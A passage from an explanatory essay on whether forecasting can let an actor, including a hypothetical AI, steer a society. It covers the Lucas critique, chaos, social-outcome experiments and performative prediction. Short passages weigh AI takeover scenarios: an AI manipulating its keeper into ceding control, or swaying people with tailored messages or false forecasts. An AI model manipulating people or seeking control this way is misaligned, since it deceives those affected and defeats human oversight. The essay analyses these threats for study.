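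Lucas argued that policymakers can't ignore shifts in behavior by assuming they will be slow. Some are immediate, such as the response to a tax that everyone knows is temporary, and slow shifts still do harm later, which policymakers should count when they decide. This is a good argument for a government that cares about the long run, but not for an actor that needs its result only briefly.

Better models can escape the critique, which applies to reduced-form relations such as the analyst's line. A forecaster who used the equation that includes expected inflation would have predicted the invented economy correctly. Lucas proposed estimating how people's behaviour varies with the policy rule they face. *Rational expectations and policy evaluation in macroeconometric models* describes a way to do something similar with existing models, by letting the expectations in them respond to each new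 policy, and applies it to two models of the American economy.

This solution requires a lot of data, because a forecaster needs records from several different policies, or experiments, to learn how behaviour varies with policy. Lucas thought it would be difficult, and perhaps impossible, to work out what rule firms had in mind when they responded to the American investment tax credit of 1962, because the policy was new. An AI that tried to steer a society with untried policies would keep running into this problem.

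Relations that seem structural can shift as well. In the invented economy the number 0.5, which sets how strongly unemployment responds to a surprise, looks like a fixed fact about firms. In Lucas's model of inflation it would not be fixed. Each seller sees the price in its own market and has to guess how much of a rise is general and how much reflects demand for its own product. The share that it puts down to its own market is

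θ = τ² / (σ² + τ²),

where τ² is the variance of prices between markets and σ² is the variance of the general price level around what people expected. If the two are equal, θ is one half. If an erratic policy triples σ², θ falls to one quarter, and the same surprise has half its former effect on output. A steerer that relies on large surprises would therefore weaken its own tool, and a forecaster that had modelled expected inflation but treated the 0.5 as fixed would go wrong again.

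The economist Samuel Hurtado found that the supposedly structural parameters of modern economic models drift in this way too. Haavelmo had foreseen the difficulty when he wrote that any system of relations might follow from a still more basic one. Grossman notes in *Counterfactuals, Forecasts, and Choice-Theoretic Modelling of Policy* that Cooley, LeRoy and Raymon showed that the logic of the Lucas critique also applies to the remedy Lucas and Sargent favoured. An analyst who compares two policy rules usually assumes that people expect each rule to last. But people who have seen rules change may expect them to change again, and act accordingly.

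A steerer doesn't need the relations it relies on to be permanent if it can re-estimate them faster than they change. An AI that measured behaviour every day would have a large advantage over economists who waited for quarterly figures. But new data only show how people responded to what the steerer has already done. If it then makes a large and unfamiliar move, it is in much the same position as the analyst who recommended 6% inflation.

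## The case that societies cannot be predicted far enough ahead to be steered

A society might be too unpredictable to steer even if nobody reacted to the forecaster. Jeffrey Heninger and Aysja Johnson give the general argument in *Superintelligence is not omniscience* (2023), written for AI Impacts, a group that researches the future of AI. They argue that real forecasters know the present only approximately, and that in some systems small errors grow until the forecast is worthless. They contrast this with an idea from the French scholar Pierre-Simon Laplace, who in 1814 imagined an intellect that could calculate the whole future because it knew every force in nature and the position of every object. In such a world, more intelligence would always bring better forecasts.

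AI Impacts' *AI Safety Arguments Affected by Chaos* (2023) uses games to illustrate the argument that some tasks have such a low ceiling that even the best possible mind would do them badly. Most adults already play noughts and crosses perfectly. Chess left a lot of room to improve on human play, and computers have done so. In pinball, nobody can plan a shot in which the ball bounces more than a few times before it returns.

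### The prediction horizon

A system is chaotic if small differences in its starting state grow exponentially. An initial error δ₀ becomes about δ₀e^(λt) after time t, where λ, the Lyapunov exponent, measures how fast errors grow. The forecast stops being useful when the error reaches the largest size the forecaster can tolerate, Δ. Solving for that moment gives the prediction horizon:

T ≈ (1/λ) ln(Δ/δ₀).

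When errors grow exponentially, even huge improvements in measurement extend a forecast only a little. If errors double every day, a forecaster who measures a thousand times more accurately gains about ten days, since ten doublings multiply an error by 1,024. To gain another ten days, she has to measure a million times more accurately than she did at first.

Heninger (2023) calculated that uncertainty about a pinball's position grows about fivefold each time the ball hits a disk. An error the size of an atom becomes as large as the disks after 12 bounces, and an error of a millimetre does so after about two. Measuring the position ten million times more precisely therefore extends the forecast from about two bounces to 12, and the laws of physics prevent forecasts much longer than that.

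Weather is the usual real-world example. Heninger and Johnson put the limit for detailed forecasts at about ten days, after which the historical average for the date is a better guide. They note that forecasts within that limit have improved steadily, and guess that this took exponentially more computing power, which would fit the formula.

The limit may be further off than meteorologists thought. In *Atmospheric Predictability Beyond 30 Days with Machine Learning* (2025), researchers used a machine-learning model to adjust the starting conditions of "hindcasts", or forecasts of past weather, which then stayed useful for at least 33 days. The gain was smaller when they tried the same adjusted conditions in a second model, so part of it probably came from correcting the first model's errors. The result shows that much better starting conditions exist, but the researchers knew how the weather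 had turned out, and a real forecaster would have to find those conditions beforehand.

The averages of a chaotic system are often predictable. Nobody can predict whether it will rain in Paris on a given day next March, but the total number of wet days can be estimated well from the usual number for March. Heninger and Johnson accept this for relatively simple chaotic systems, but describe two kinds where it fails. In one, the averages themselves drift unpredictably. In the other, the system can settle into quite different patterns depending on tiny differences at the start. A country on the edge of civil war may be like that, since averages from its peaceful years are a poor guide to what follows if war breaks out.

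### Are people and societies chaotic?

AI Impacts' *Chaos in Humans* (2023) reviews experiments in which single neurons and small networks of neurons behaved chaotically, in some cases with errors doubling within milliseconds. The evidence for whole brains is less clear, and scientists disagree about whether normal electrical recordings from the scalp show chaos or noise. AI Impacts argues that even a perfect copy of a brain would soon stop matching the original, so an AI could not manipulate someone by simulating their reactions to thousands of messages and sending the best one.

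That would rule out only a very demanding kind of manipulation. Advertisers influence people without simulating their neurons, and AI Impacts accepts that rules of thumb about how people behave may be the best forecasts available. The argument works better against stories in which an AI says one odd sentence to its keeper, who then speaks to a colleague in a slightly different tone, starting a long chain of events that ends with the AI in control. The AI would have to predict too many chaotic steps.

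Chaos in brains need not make societies chaotic, because small disturbances can average out at a larger scale, as they do when thousands of drivers cross a bridge. AI Impacts reports little about chaos in societies themselves and says it has little expertise on the subject. Traffic can flow chaotically. There is also disputed evidence of chaos in financial markets, where traders would probably exploit any pattern they found until it disappeared. There is no agreed value of λ for public opinion, so the horizon formula is at most an analogy there.

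### Steering with small pushes

*Chaos alone is no bar to superintelligence*, a forum post, argues that if tiny disturbances can change the future of a chaotic system, tiny deliberate pushes should be able to steer it. It also argues that chaos limits human planning too, yet humans still achieve a great deal. To show that an AI could do no better, someone would have to show that people have already found almost all the regularities in the world.

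The post credits the mathematician John von Neumann with the idea of controlling what one cannot predict. The best-known wording is "All stable processes we shall predict. All unstable processes we shall control." *Unstable Quotes*, from Today in Science History, says this is Freeman Dyson's description of a talk von Neumann gave around 1950, not a direct quotation. Von Neumann did have high hopes for controlling the weather. According to the American Institute of Physics history *Climate Modification Schemes*, he called leading scientists to Princeton at the end of 1945, where they agreed that people might be able to change the weather deliberately. Ten years later, in *Can We Survive Technology?*, he expected such interventions within a few decades and thought they might weaken hurricanes. But his main example was melting ice fields by spreading a thin layer of coloured matter over them,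 which would have taken investment on the scale of a railway system. That would be a large intervention with a fairly predictable average effect, and it would not exploit chaos.

*Controlling Chaos* (Ott, Grebogi and Yorke, 1990) describes a way to steer a chaotic system with small pushes. Such a system never settles down, but it keeps passing close to cycles that it would repeat for ever if nothing disturbed it. These cycles are unstable, so the system soon drifts away. The controller records the system's behaviour, finds some of the cycles and picks the most useful one. She measures how fast the system leaves that cycle and how it responds when she adjusts a setting slightly. Then she waits until the system comes close to the cycle, and adjusts the setting on every round to keep it there.

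Suppose the system's distance from the chosen cycle, d, doubles on each round, and the controller can add a push u of at most 0.1 in either direction:

next d = 2d + u.

If d is 0.04, a push of −0.08 brings it to zero. If d is more than 0.1, even the strongest push cannot stop it growing, so she has to wait until the system passes closer. Once she has brought d to zero, she needs pushes of no more than 0.02 to correct random disturbances of up to 0.01 per round. If she stops pushing, an error of 0.01 grows to 1.28 in seven rounds.

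The method doesn't require the system's equations, only knowledge of how the system behaves near the chosen cycle. Within months, other physicists had used it to switch a real physical system between two cycles at will. Ott and colleagues argued that chaos can even be an advantage, because a small push changes a stable system only slightly. But when the pushes are small, halving their maximum size at least doubles the average wait before the controller can bring the system under control. The method also works only for cycles that the system already passes near.

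Later simulations show how much forecasting such control needs. Miyoshi and Sun (2022), in *Control simulation experiment with Lorenz's butterfly attractor*, used a three-variable model whose state circles in one region for a while and then jumps unpredictably to another, and tried to keep it in one region. Their controller ran three forecasts from noisy measurements and pushed the system whenever any forecast showed a jump. With the best settings, pushes about 3% as large as the typical measurement error were enough. Random pushes were ineffective, and success was rare when the forecasts covered less than about two and a half circuits. Control therefore required good forecasts, but only over a short period, because the controller kept making new ones.

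*Data-driven Exploration of Tropical Cyclone's Controllability* (Sawada, Minamide and colleagues, 2025) applied a related method to a detailed simulation of a tropical cyclone. Every hour for three days, the program ran 100 one-hour forecasts and chose where to remove water vapour near the sea surface. This weakened the storm, and the area treated at any one time could be under 1,000 square kilometres, compared with roughly 100,000 in an earlier proposal to cool the ocean. The version that intervened least failed. Even the small interventions were equivalent to cutting local evaporation by 25 to 50%, and the program had accurate measurements every ten kilometres, which are not available for any real storm.

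Attempts to control the weather outside simulations have a poor record. From 1962 to 1981, Project Stormfury tried to weaken hurricanes by seeding clouds, but Sawada and colleagues note that researchers could not confirm a robust effect. *Convex Optimization of Initial Perturbations toward Quantitative Weather Control* (2024) found no study that had controlled severe weather in the real world. In the seventy years since von Neumann's essay, weather forecasting has improved far more than weather control.

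### Why a society is harder to hold than a storm

To steer a system, you have to know how it responds near the state you want. Ott and colleagues could learn this because their system kept returning to almost the same states. A society may pass through a situation only once. Its measured responses may also change when people's expectations do, whereas the laws that govern a storm don't change when someone tries to steer it.

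The controller also has to keep pushing. According to AI Impacts, controlling a chaotic system requires being able to act on the same kind of thing that the uncertainty comes from, before errors have time to grow. A government that can change tax rates once a year cannot cancel a rumour that doubles its audience every day. A commenter on *Superintelligence is not omniscience* argued that if an AI has to keep nudging a person's chaotic mind to hold it in place, a nature retreat would be enough to clear the influence. This may be too hopeful, since some beliefs and habits are stable enough to last without further nudging.

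Finally, rivals with fast feedback can cancel the steerer's pushes. In the invented example, if a rival answers each push with an equal one in the opposite direction, d doubles as if nobody were steering. The rival could also make some decisions at random so the steerer could not anticipate them. Unlike weather, a campaign to change a country's politics nearly always has such opponents. These problems make lasting control of an unstable society very difficult, though a single push just before a deadline is much easier.

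### Hit songs in parallel worlds

*Experimental Study of Inequality and Unpredictability in an Artificial Cultural Market* (2006) offers better evidence on society than analogies with weather do. Matthew Salganik, Peter Dodds and Duncan Watts tested how predictable success is by running the same market several times. They built a website where 14,341 people, most recruited through a site for teenagers, could listen to 48 songs by unknown bands and download the ones they liked. Some participants chose without knowing what others had done. The researchers randomly assigned the rest to one of eight separate "worlds", where they saw how many times earlier visitors to that world had downloaded each song. Every world began with the same songs and no downloads.

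The worlds ended up with different hits. The songs that people liked best when they chose alone rarely did badly, and the least liked rarely did well, but the others could finish almost anywhere. Watts later gave the example of "Lockdown" by the band 52metro, which ranked 26th of the 48 songs among people who chose alone, but first in one world and 40th in another. The differences were larger in a second version of the experiment, which made popularity more visible by listing the songs in order of downloads.

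A forecaster who knew the quality of every song and the tastes of the whole audience could not have named each world's winner in advance, because the worlds did not differ in those respects. The winner depended on who happened to arrive first and what they chose. But an operator who controlled the download counts could push many songs up or down without being able to predict which would succeed on their own. In *Leading the Herd Astray* (2008), Salganik and Watts reversed the popularity rankings in a similar market with 12,207 participants, so that the least downloaded songs appeared to be the most popular. For most songs, the false popularity became real over time. However, the very best songs recovered in the long run, and people downloaded fewer songs overall.

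Travis Martin, Jake Hofman and colleagues found a similar limit outside the laboratory. In *Exploring Limits to Prediction in Complex Social Systems* (2016), they tried to predict how widely posts would spread on Twitter, using large amounts of data on users, content and past performance. Their best models explained less than half of the variation.

### The lives of 4,242 families

Salganik, Ian Lundberg and colleagues tested predictions about individual lives in the Fragile Families Challenge, which they report in *Measuring the predictability of life outcomes with a scientific mass collaboration* (2020). The challenge used data from a study of children born in large American cities around 2000, in which researchers had collected 12,942 variables on 4,242 families between the child's birth and age nine. The organisers gave teams these data, along with six outcomes at age 15 for half of the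 families, and asked them to predict the outcomes for the rest. The outcomes included the child's school grades, whether the family had been evicted and how much material hardship it faced.

The organisers scored 160 teams by R², which is 0 for a model no better than guessing the average for everyone and 1 for perfect prediction. The best scores were about 0.2 for grades and material hardship, and about 0.05 for the other four outcomes. At an R² of 0.2, the typical error is only 11% smaller than from guessing the average, and at 0.05 it is less than 3% smaller. Complex machine-learning models did only slightly better than a simple model with four variables the organisers had chosen beforehand. The teams' models also tended to mispredict the same families.

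The low scores may partly reflect the small sample, since the number of variables per family was three times the number of families. In *The origins of unpredictability in life outcome prediction tasks* (2024), Lundberg and colleagues interviewed 40 of the families to find out what the models had missed. Some errors came from events that happened after the data were collected, and others from things the survey had not measured or had measured badly. More data could reduce the second kind of error. The researchers concluded that unpredictability should be expected in many such tasks, even with complex algorithms and large datasets.

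Researchers have since moved to much larger datasets. In *Using sequences of life-events to predict human lives* (2024), Germans Savcisens and colleagues trained a system similar to a language model on Danish records of health, work and income. It predicted early death better than existing methods did. In *The Book of Life Approach* (2025), Mark Verhagen and colleagues turned Dutch population records into more than 100 million texts about people's lives for a language model to read. They showed that this was feasible, but not that it raises the limit on how well lives can be predicted. Better prediction of deaths suggests that the scores from 2020 are not a limit for every outcome, but illness shows up in medical records years before a death, and there may be no such early signs of an eviction.

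### Is the ceiling close to human level?

The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor apply this reasoning to AI in *AI as Normal Technology* (2025). They argue that chess is a misleading guide to how far AI can surpass people, because few real tasks expose human limits so badly. In many other tasks, they argue, much of the error comes from chance, so no amount of intelligence can remove it. They predict that AI will not meaningfully outperform trained people at forecasting events such as elections, especially if the people work in teams with simple software. They also predict that it will not meaningfully outperform them at persuading others to act against their own interests, and they criticise tests of persuasion in which people lose nothing by changing their minds.

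Even if there is a ceiling on prediction, people may not be close to it. Two forecasters can face the same unavoidable chance while one misses information that the other uses. The Fragile Families results give Narayanan and Kapoor some support, since sophisticated methods gained little over simple ones, but they concern individual lives, not elections. The 2026 forecasting contests don't settle the matter either. The best AI systems had only just drawn level with professional forecasters, which is what we would expect whether both had reached the same ceiling or the AI systems were on their way past human performance.

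Boaz Barak and Ben Edelman argue that high intelligence helps most with short-term goals, where detailed prediction is possible. They cite Swedish data in which doctors, lawyers and economists had higher cognitive ability than mayors, members of parliament and chief executives. AI Impacts suggests another explanation for the data, that leaders may also need charisma. It also doubts that people with narrow AI tools could compete with a superintelligence.

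### What may still be predictable

The results on songs and families concern individual cases, but someone steering a society may care only about overall outcomes. In the music market, nobody could have predicted which song would win, but showing people the download counts made success more unequal in all eight worlds. An operator who wanted a few songs to take most of the downloads could have relied on that effect without knowing which songs would win. Likewise, a model that predicts one child's grades poorly may predict the average for 10,000 children well, unless a shared shock, such as a pandemic that closes schools, affects them all.

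The effects of some policies are predictable in the same way. The World Health Organization estimates that a 10% rise in tobacco prices reduces consumption by about 4% in rich countries. A finance minister can use that figure without knowing which smokers will quit or when. The figure may change if smuggling grows or people expect a tax increase to be temporary, but chaos in smokers' brains is no reason to distrust it. Reducing smoking is therefore much easier than making a particular unknown politician president in twenty years.

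Elections fall between the two, because a total decides a particular outcome. In 2000, an official margin of 537 votes in Florida decided the American presidency. A forecaster could have predicted Florida's vote shares to within a tenth of a percentage point and still not have known who would win, or which policies the country would have for the next four years. Someone who saw in late October how close Florida was would have needed to change very few votes to change the result, but nobody could have planned in 1990 to change them.

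## The case that a forecast can allow for its own effects

Morgenstern's objection leaves open whether a forecaster could choose a number that comes true after people have acted on it. Grunberg and Modigliani (1954) asked this question in *The Predictability of Social Events*. In the wheat example, a forecast of 120 led to a price of 105. If the service had forecast no change from 100, nobody would have shipped extra wheat and the price would have reached 120. Suppose that between these two forecasts, each extra unit in the forecast lowers the actual price by 0.75. A forecast of about 111.4 is then correct, because merchants who read it ship some extra wheat, but less than they would on a forecast of 120, and the price ends at about 111.4.

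In the same year, Herbert Simon made the same argument about elections. The three economists' theorem has two main conditions. The outcome must lie between fixed limits, as a vote share does, and it must respond continuously to the forecast, so that a tiny change in the forecast never makes the outcome jump.

The proof for a single number is short. Let p be the published forecast and R(p) the outcome that follows, both on a scale from 0 to 1. The gap R(p) − p cannot be negative when p is 0 or positive when p is 1, because no outcome falls outside the scale. If R is continuous, the gap must therefore equal zero for some p from 0 to 1, and at that point R(p) = p, so the forecast matches the outcome. For forecasts of several quantities at once, Brouwer's fixed-point theorem, a result from topology, replaces the last step.

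Votes come in whole numbers, so a real electorate's response is never perfectly continuous. But some forecast will still be right to within one vote, as long as adding one vote to the forecast never changes the result by more than one vote.

People also have to believe the forecast, the forecaster has to know how they will respond, and a correct forecast has to exist. These conditions are harder to dismiss. In *On the predictability of economic events*, Jordan (1980) found that a model of a whole economy under uncertainty may have no statistically correct public prediction, even if the economy is otherwise well behaved, unless the prediction uses only a very narrow class of data. Grunberg (1986), in *Predictability and Reflexivity*, still held that most self-defeating forecasts of social events have at least one correct alternative. The theorem refutes the claim that public forecasts must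 always fail, but applying it to a particular market or election requires evidence about how people respond there.

### What election forecasts do to turnout

Researchers have measured some of these responses in voting. Westwood, Messing and Lelkes (2020), in *Projecting Confidence*, ran an online voting game with 1,171 people. Players started with $15 and joined a random team in each of five rounds. They saw a forecast and then decided whether to pay $1 to vote, which they believed would raise their team's chances. Each member of the winning team gained $2, and each member of the losing team lost $2. When the forecast put a team's chance of winning 20 percentage points away from even odds, voting fell by 3.4%, and at 40 points it fell by 6.9%. Forecasts of the teams' vote shares had no detectable effect on voting.

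A second experiment, with 4,151 people, suggests why the two kinds of forecast differ. Westwood and colleagues described the same polling either as a 55% share of the vote or as an 87% chance of winning. On average, people who saw the vote share expected the candidate to get 56.5% of the vote, while those who saw the chance of winning expected 64.6%, a landslide.

The work started a public argument, which Andrew Gelman (2020) reviewed in *So what about that claim that probabilistic election forecasts depress voter turnout*. The political analyst Nate Silver objected that the experiments had found people underconfident, not overconfident. He was right on one measure, since people who saw the 87% figure put the candidate's chance at only about 70%. But they also expected far too large a margin, and it may be the margin that makes voting seem pointless. Oleg Urminsky and Lucy Shen had also found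 that people misread such forecasts, but found no significant effect on whether people intended to vote. One of the turnout researchers replied that intentions are a poor test, because saying you will vote takes no effort, and 93% of people in their own survey said they would. Urminsky also pointed out that people misread forecasts least in close races, where a few abstentions could matter. Gelman concluded that he did not know whether forecasts could swing an election.

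Evidence also comes from real voters. Until 2005, France's western overseas territories voted after television had announced the mainland's exit polls, which were very accurate. A reform then moved their vote to the day before the mainland's. *Exit Polls, Turnout, and Bandwagon Voting* (Morton, Muller and colleagues, 2015) compares elections before and after the change. It estimates that knowing the exit polls reduced turnout by about 11 percentage points and made those who did vote more likely to choose the expected winner. In the 2017 presidential runoff, Belgian and Swiss media released exit polls while the French were still voting. *Exit polls and voter turnout in the 2017 French elections* estimates that this reduced turnout by 3 to 4 points. An exit poll leaves much less doubt about the result than a forecast published weeks earlier, so ordinary forecasts probably have smaller effects.

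A forecaster can use the result of the voting game to work out a forecast that allows for its own effects. Gelman gives the example of a candidate expected to win 52% of the vote, with a standard error of 2 points, which gives her an 84% chance of winning. Suppose that 1.7% of her supporters stay home for every ten points by which her forecast chance of winning exceeds 50%, in line with the game, and that her opponent's supporters are unaffected. The second assumption exaggerates the effect, because there was no sign in the game that one side responded more than the other.

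If the forecaster publishes an 84% chance that the candidate will win, nearly 6% of her supporters stay at home. Her expected share of the vote then falls to 50.5%, and her real chance of winning falls to 60%. If the forecaster publishes 60%, fewer supporters stay at home and her real chance is 78%. If the forecaster publishes 71%, her real chance is also 71%, so the forecast is correct.

Someone who wanted the candidate to lose would do better to publish 99% than the correct forecast of 71%, because 99% would cut her chance to about 47%. In this example, a false forecast can steer the result more than the correct one can, but only if voters trust it, and they might not if other forecasters were publishing 71%.

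A false forecast can move people, as a mistake in 2018 showed. On the night of the US congressional elections, the website FiveThirtyEight misread partial counts, and its live forecast briefly gave the Republicans a 60% chance of winning the House of Representatives. Westwood and colleagues report that the Republicans' odds on a betting market then rose above 50%, and that yields on US government bonds jumped by 2 to 4 hundredths of a percentage point. This was a single event, though financial experts noted that little else happening at the time could explain the jump.

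### When more than one forecast would come true

Under the theorem, at least one forecast comes true, but there may be several. Suppose a trusted analyst forecasts what share of a bank's customers will withdraw their savings this week. If she forecasts 2%, everyone stays calm and 2% withdraw, but if she forecasts 90%, there is a run on the bank and 90% withdraw. Both forecasts would be correct, so she can decide whether the bank survives without publishing a false number, and nobody could detect this by checking her record. A commenter on Gelman's post saw the same difficulty in elections, where the data cannot settle a candidate's chance of winning if several forecasts are valid.

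This is the most direct route from accurate forecasting to control, but it requires people to respond very strongly to the forecast. Two different forecasts can each come true only if moving from the lower to the higher raises the outcome by the same amount. If the analyst forecasts that 90% of customers will withdraw instead of 2%, the share who withdraw has to rise by 88 percentage points. The turnout effects in the voting game were far weaker, and they ran in the opposite direction for a candidate who was ahead. Bank runs and panic buying are more plausible cases, because each person has a reason to do whatever they expect the others to do.

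### Models that change their own data

Grunberg, Modigliani and Simon showed that a correct forecast can exist but gave no efficient way to find one. They also dealt with central forecasts of a price or an election result, whereas a machine-learning model may make a separate prediction for each of a million people. Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues (2020) founded the field of performative prediction with a framework for models whose predictions change the data they are meant to predict.

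The framework describes a model by its parameters, θ, which are the numbers that training adjusts. The distribution map, D, gives the distribution of data that results from putting each possible model into use. If ℓ(z; θ) is the loss, or penalty, for the model's error on one case z, then the performative risk is

PR(θ) = E[ℓ(z; θ)], with z drawn from D(θ).

This is the model's average loss on the data that its own use produces. Ordinary machine learning assumes that D(θ) is the same for every θ.

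Once a model's use changes the data, the model can be good in two senses. It is performatively stable if no other model would do better on the data that its own use produces. It is performatively optimal if it has the lowest performative risk, which is a model's expected loss on the data that its own use would produce. Stability is fairly easy to check by collecting current data and seeing whether retraining would change the model. According to *Dissecting Performative Prediction* (Kehrenberg, Sanguino Bautiste and colleagues, 2026), optimality is much harder to establish because it depends on what would happen under every untried model. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner compare stable models to echo chambers, since a stable model's users see nothing that challenges it.

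Perdomo and colleagues illustrate the difference with a biased coin whose bias depends partly on the prediction. The same mathematics fits a lender. Suppose half of its customers have steady incomes and half do not, and it predicts who will make every payment on time. Customers with good predictions get lower interest rates, which makes it easier for them to pay. The model predicts a chance of ½ + θ for those with steady incomes and ½ − θ for the others. Their true chances are

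½ + 0.1 + 0.2θ and ½ − 0.1 − 0.2θ.

The 0.1 is the difference that income makes by itself, and the 0.2 is the strength of the response to the prediction.

### Retraining until the model settles

Companies usually deal with changing data by retraining their models on the latest figures. Suppose the lender starts with θ = 0, which predicts 50% for everybody, and sees that 60% of customers with steady incomes pay on time. It retrains, predicts 60% for them, offers them better rates, and finds that 62% pay. In the second round it predicts 62%, and 62.4% pay. In the third it predicts 62.4%, and 62.48% pay. The predictions are approaching 62.5%, where they would match the outcomes. Each round removes four fifths of the remaining distance, which falls from 12.5 percentage points to 2.5, then 0.5, then 0.1.

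Perdomo and colleagues proved that retraining settles in this way whenever

ε < γ/β,

and that the distance from the stable model after k rounds is at most (εβ/γ)ᵏ times the distance at the start. The sensitivity, ε, is the most that the data can shift for each unit of change in the model's parameters. They measure the shift by the "earth mover's distance", the least amount of probability that has to move, multiplied by how far it moves, to turn one distribution into the other. The other two symbols describe the loss. A large γ means that the loss curves steeply around its minimum, so that the data point clearly to one best model. A large β means that a small change in the data can greatly change the direction in which training pushes the parameters.

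For the lender, ε is 0.2. With squared error, β and γ are both 2 if we count only shifts in who pays, since customers' incomes don't change. The factor εβ/γ is therefore 0.2, which matches the figures above. If the response were stronger than the theorem allows, retraining might never settle. In an example from Perdomo and colleagues, an event is certain to happen if the forecast is below one half and certain not to happen otherwise. Retraining then makes the forecast alternate between 1 and 0 for ever, much as drivers can keep switching between two roads.

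The theorem implies that if a population responds only mildly to forecasts, a few rounds of ordinary retraining are enough to account for the response, and forecasters don't need to understand why people respond.

### Learning and steering

The lender's optimal model differs from its stable one. Performative risk is lowest when θ is about 0.167, which means predicting a 66.7% chance that a customer with a steady income will pay on time. Only 63.3% of these customers then do, so the prediction is too high. The optimal model still has a slightly lower average squared error than the stable model, 0.2333 against 0.2344, because its exaggerated predictions widen the difference between the two groups' interest rates. This moves both groups' repayment rates further from 50%, which makes their behaviour easier to predict.

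Hardt and Mendler-Dünner separate the two ways in which a model can reduce its error. If φ is the model now in use and θ a possible replacement, then

PR(θ) = Risk(θ, D(φ)) + [Risk(θ, D(θ)) − Risk(θ, D(φ))],

where Risk(θ, D(φ)) is the average loss of θ on the data that φ produces. They call the first term learning, because it measures how well the new model fits people as they are now. The part in brackets is steering, the change in loss that comes from changing the people. If the lender replaces its stable model with the optimal one, the fit to current customers gets worse by 0.0017, but steering reduces the error by 0.0028, for a net gain of about 0.001.

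Steering in this sense means moving people to wherever the model's loss is lower. If the loss is prediction error, that may be a state nobody wants. But the mathematics also allows other losses. *Revisiting the Predictability of Performative, Social Events* (Perdomo, 2025) mentions one that falls as the outcome rises, whatever the forecast was. Training a model to minimise that loss would favour forecasts that raise the outcome, whether or not they were accurate. How far they could raise it depends on the operator's performative power, meaning how much the operator can change people's behaviour by changing the algorithm.

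In medicine, a model's accuracy does not always show whether it helps patients. *When Predictions Shape Reality* (Fybish and Susnjak, 2025) describes hospital models that predict which patients will soon have to return. If doctors respond to a high-risk prediction with extra care and the patient stays well, the prediction was wrong even though it helped the patient. A model that predicts death can have the opposite problem. If doctors stop life-saving treatment because of a prediction, the patient may die as a result, and the death will count as a correct prediction.

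### Accurate forecasts for any response

Retraining is only guaranteed to settle if people's responses are mild and smooth, and many real responses are neither. For example, a school that gives extra help to every student below a certain score treats two nearly identical students very differently if the cutoff falls between them. Perdomo proved that even then, a forecaster can find predictions that are calibrated to within a small error, however the outcomes depend on them. Calibration is a different standard of success, and for a yes-or-no outcome it means that events with a 70% forecast happen 70% of the time. He also showed that finding these predictions takes little more computing than ordinary machine learning.

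His method adapts algorithms that mathematicians designed for a harder problem, in which an opponent sees each forecast before choosing the outcome. One of them, called K29, keeps a record of its past errors. For each number it could announce next, it calculates whether its past forecasts near that number have tended to be too low or too high. If they were too low near 0.3 and too high near 0.6, it announces a number between the two where the errors balance. Because there is no existing bias at that number, the next outcome cannot add to one. If its forecasts have been too low even near 1, it announces 1, which cannot be too low.

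K29 adapts the 1950s argument. Grunberg, Modigliani and Simon needed the public's response to be continuous so that the gap between forecast and outcome would cross zero. K29 requires only that its own error record vary continuously with p, which the programmer can arrange. After n rounds, Perdomo's forecaster makes each new prediction by picking one of its n past prediction rules at random. The remaining error shrinks in proportion to 1/√n, so halving it takes four times as many rounds.

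Perdomo uses a hypothetical event to show that calibration is a weak guarantee. The event happens with probability p + 0.01 if the published forecast p is one half or less, and with probability p − 0.01 if p is more than one half. No single forecast is exactly right, because the public's response always moves the probability one percentage point away from it. The theorem from the 1950s does not apply because the response jumps at one half.

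A forecaster can get around this problem by choosing at random between two forecasts. Suppose it tosses a coin and announces either 50% or 50.1%. After the first announcement the event happens 51% of the time, and after the second 49.1% of the time. The average forecast and the average outcome are both 50.05%. If the forecaster brings the two forecasts closer together, no test that treats nearly equal forecasts nearly alike will detect a problem.

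Yet these forecasts are almost useless. The forecaster always says about one half, so the squared error is about 0.25 whether or not the event happens, which is the worst any forecast can do here. If the forecaster instead announced 0, the event would happen only 1% of the time and the squared error would average 0.01. Announcing 1 would make the event happen 99% of the time, with the same average error.

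In this example, the forecaster has nearly complete control over the event, and the calibrated forecasts make no use of it. Requiring accuracy would put almost no limit on how the forecaster could use that control, since every possible announcement is right to within one percentage point. The two most accurate announcements, 0 and 1, lead to opposite outcomes. Whether a forecaster scored on accuracy would have a reason to choose between them depends on its incentives.

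People's reactions to a forecast therefore do not make accurate forecasting impossible, but a record of accuracy alone does not show that a forecaster can steer a society. Showing that would require changing the forecast and measuring how far the outcome moves.

### Where the theorems stop

These results depend on conditions that a real society may not meet, such as limits on how high or low an outcome can go. If people always outdo a published target by one unit, so that R(p) = p + 1, no forecast comes true, even though the response is smooth. This is a minor problem for vote shares, which can't exceed 100 percent, and a larger one for prices in a runaway inflation.

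Perdomo's result also needs many trials. By his formula, 10,000 trials are enough to guarantee, with 95% confidence, that a forecaster's average bias is below about 0.08, on a scale where outcomes run from 0 to 1. Guaranteeing a bias below 0.01 would take more than 600,000. These are worst-case guarantees, and a forecaster would often do better. A video platform can collect that many trials in a day, while the United States has held only about sixty presidential elections. The trials must also come from the same population, and each person's outcome can depend only on their own features and prediction. That excludes cases where one person's prediction affects someone else's outcome, as when one driver's route advice slows down everybody behind her.

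The most doubtful condition is that the way people respond to forecasts never changes. In the basic framework, as Kehrenberg and colleagues put it, people react to each model as if it were the first one anybody had used. The Lucas critique gives reasons to expect that their response will change. Suppose that after a few surprising results, voters in the election example respond only half as strongly to forecasts as before. The forecast that comes true is then about 76%, and a forecaster who still publishes 71% will be wrong.

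Researchers have begun to relax this condition. Kehrenberg and colleagues describe a version of the framework with memory, in which a model's effect depends on what came before it. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner report that Brown and colleagues proved in 2022 that retraining still settles in such a setting if the response is mild enough. They also report that Góis and colleagues have modelled people who lose trust in a forecaster after inaccurate predictions. These models let people's behaviour depend on the past, but someone still has to specify how. They do not cover a population that works out what the forecaster is doing and invents a new way to respond.

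Several forecasters may also try to influence the same people. If two websites publish different odds for the election, voters respond to some mixture of them, so the number that would come true for one site depends on what the other publishes. According to Hardt and Mendler-Dünner, Narang and colleagues showed in 2023 that competing models can still reach a stable point when they all retrain at once, again under conditions on the loss and on how people respond. At that point, each owner has the best model available given what the others are doing, but may not have the outcome they wanted.

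## How often patterns broke when policy acted on them

The four positions differ first on how long patterns of behaviour last once someone acts on them. Economic policy provides decades of evidence on this, because governments have acted on estimated patterns and published the results.

### The Phillips curve in the 1970s

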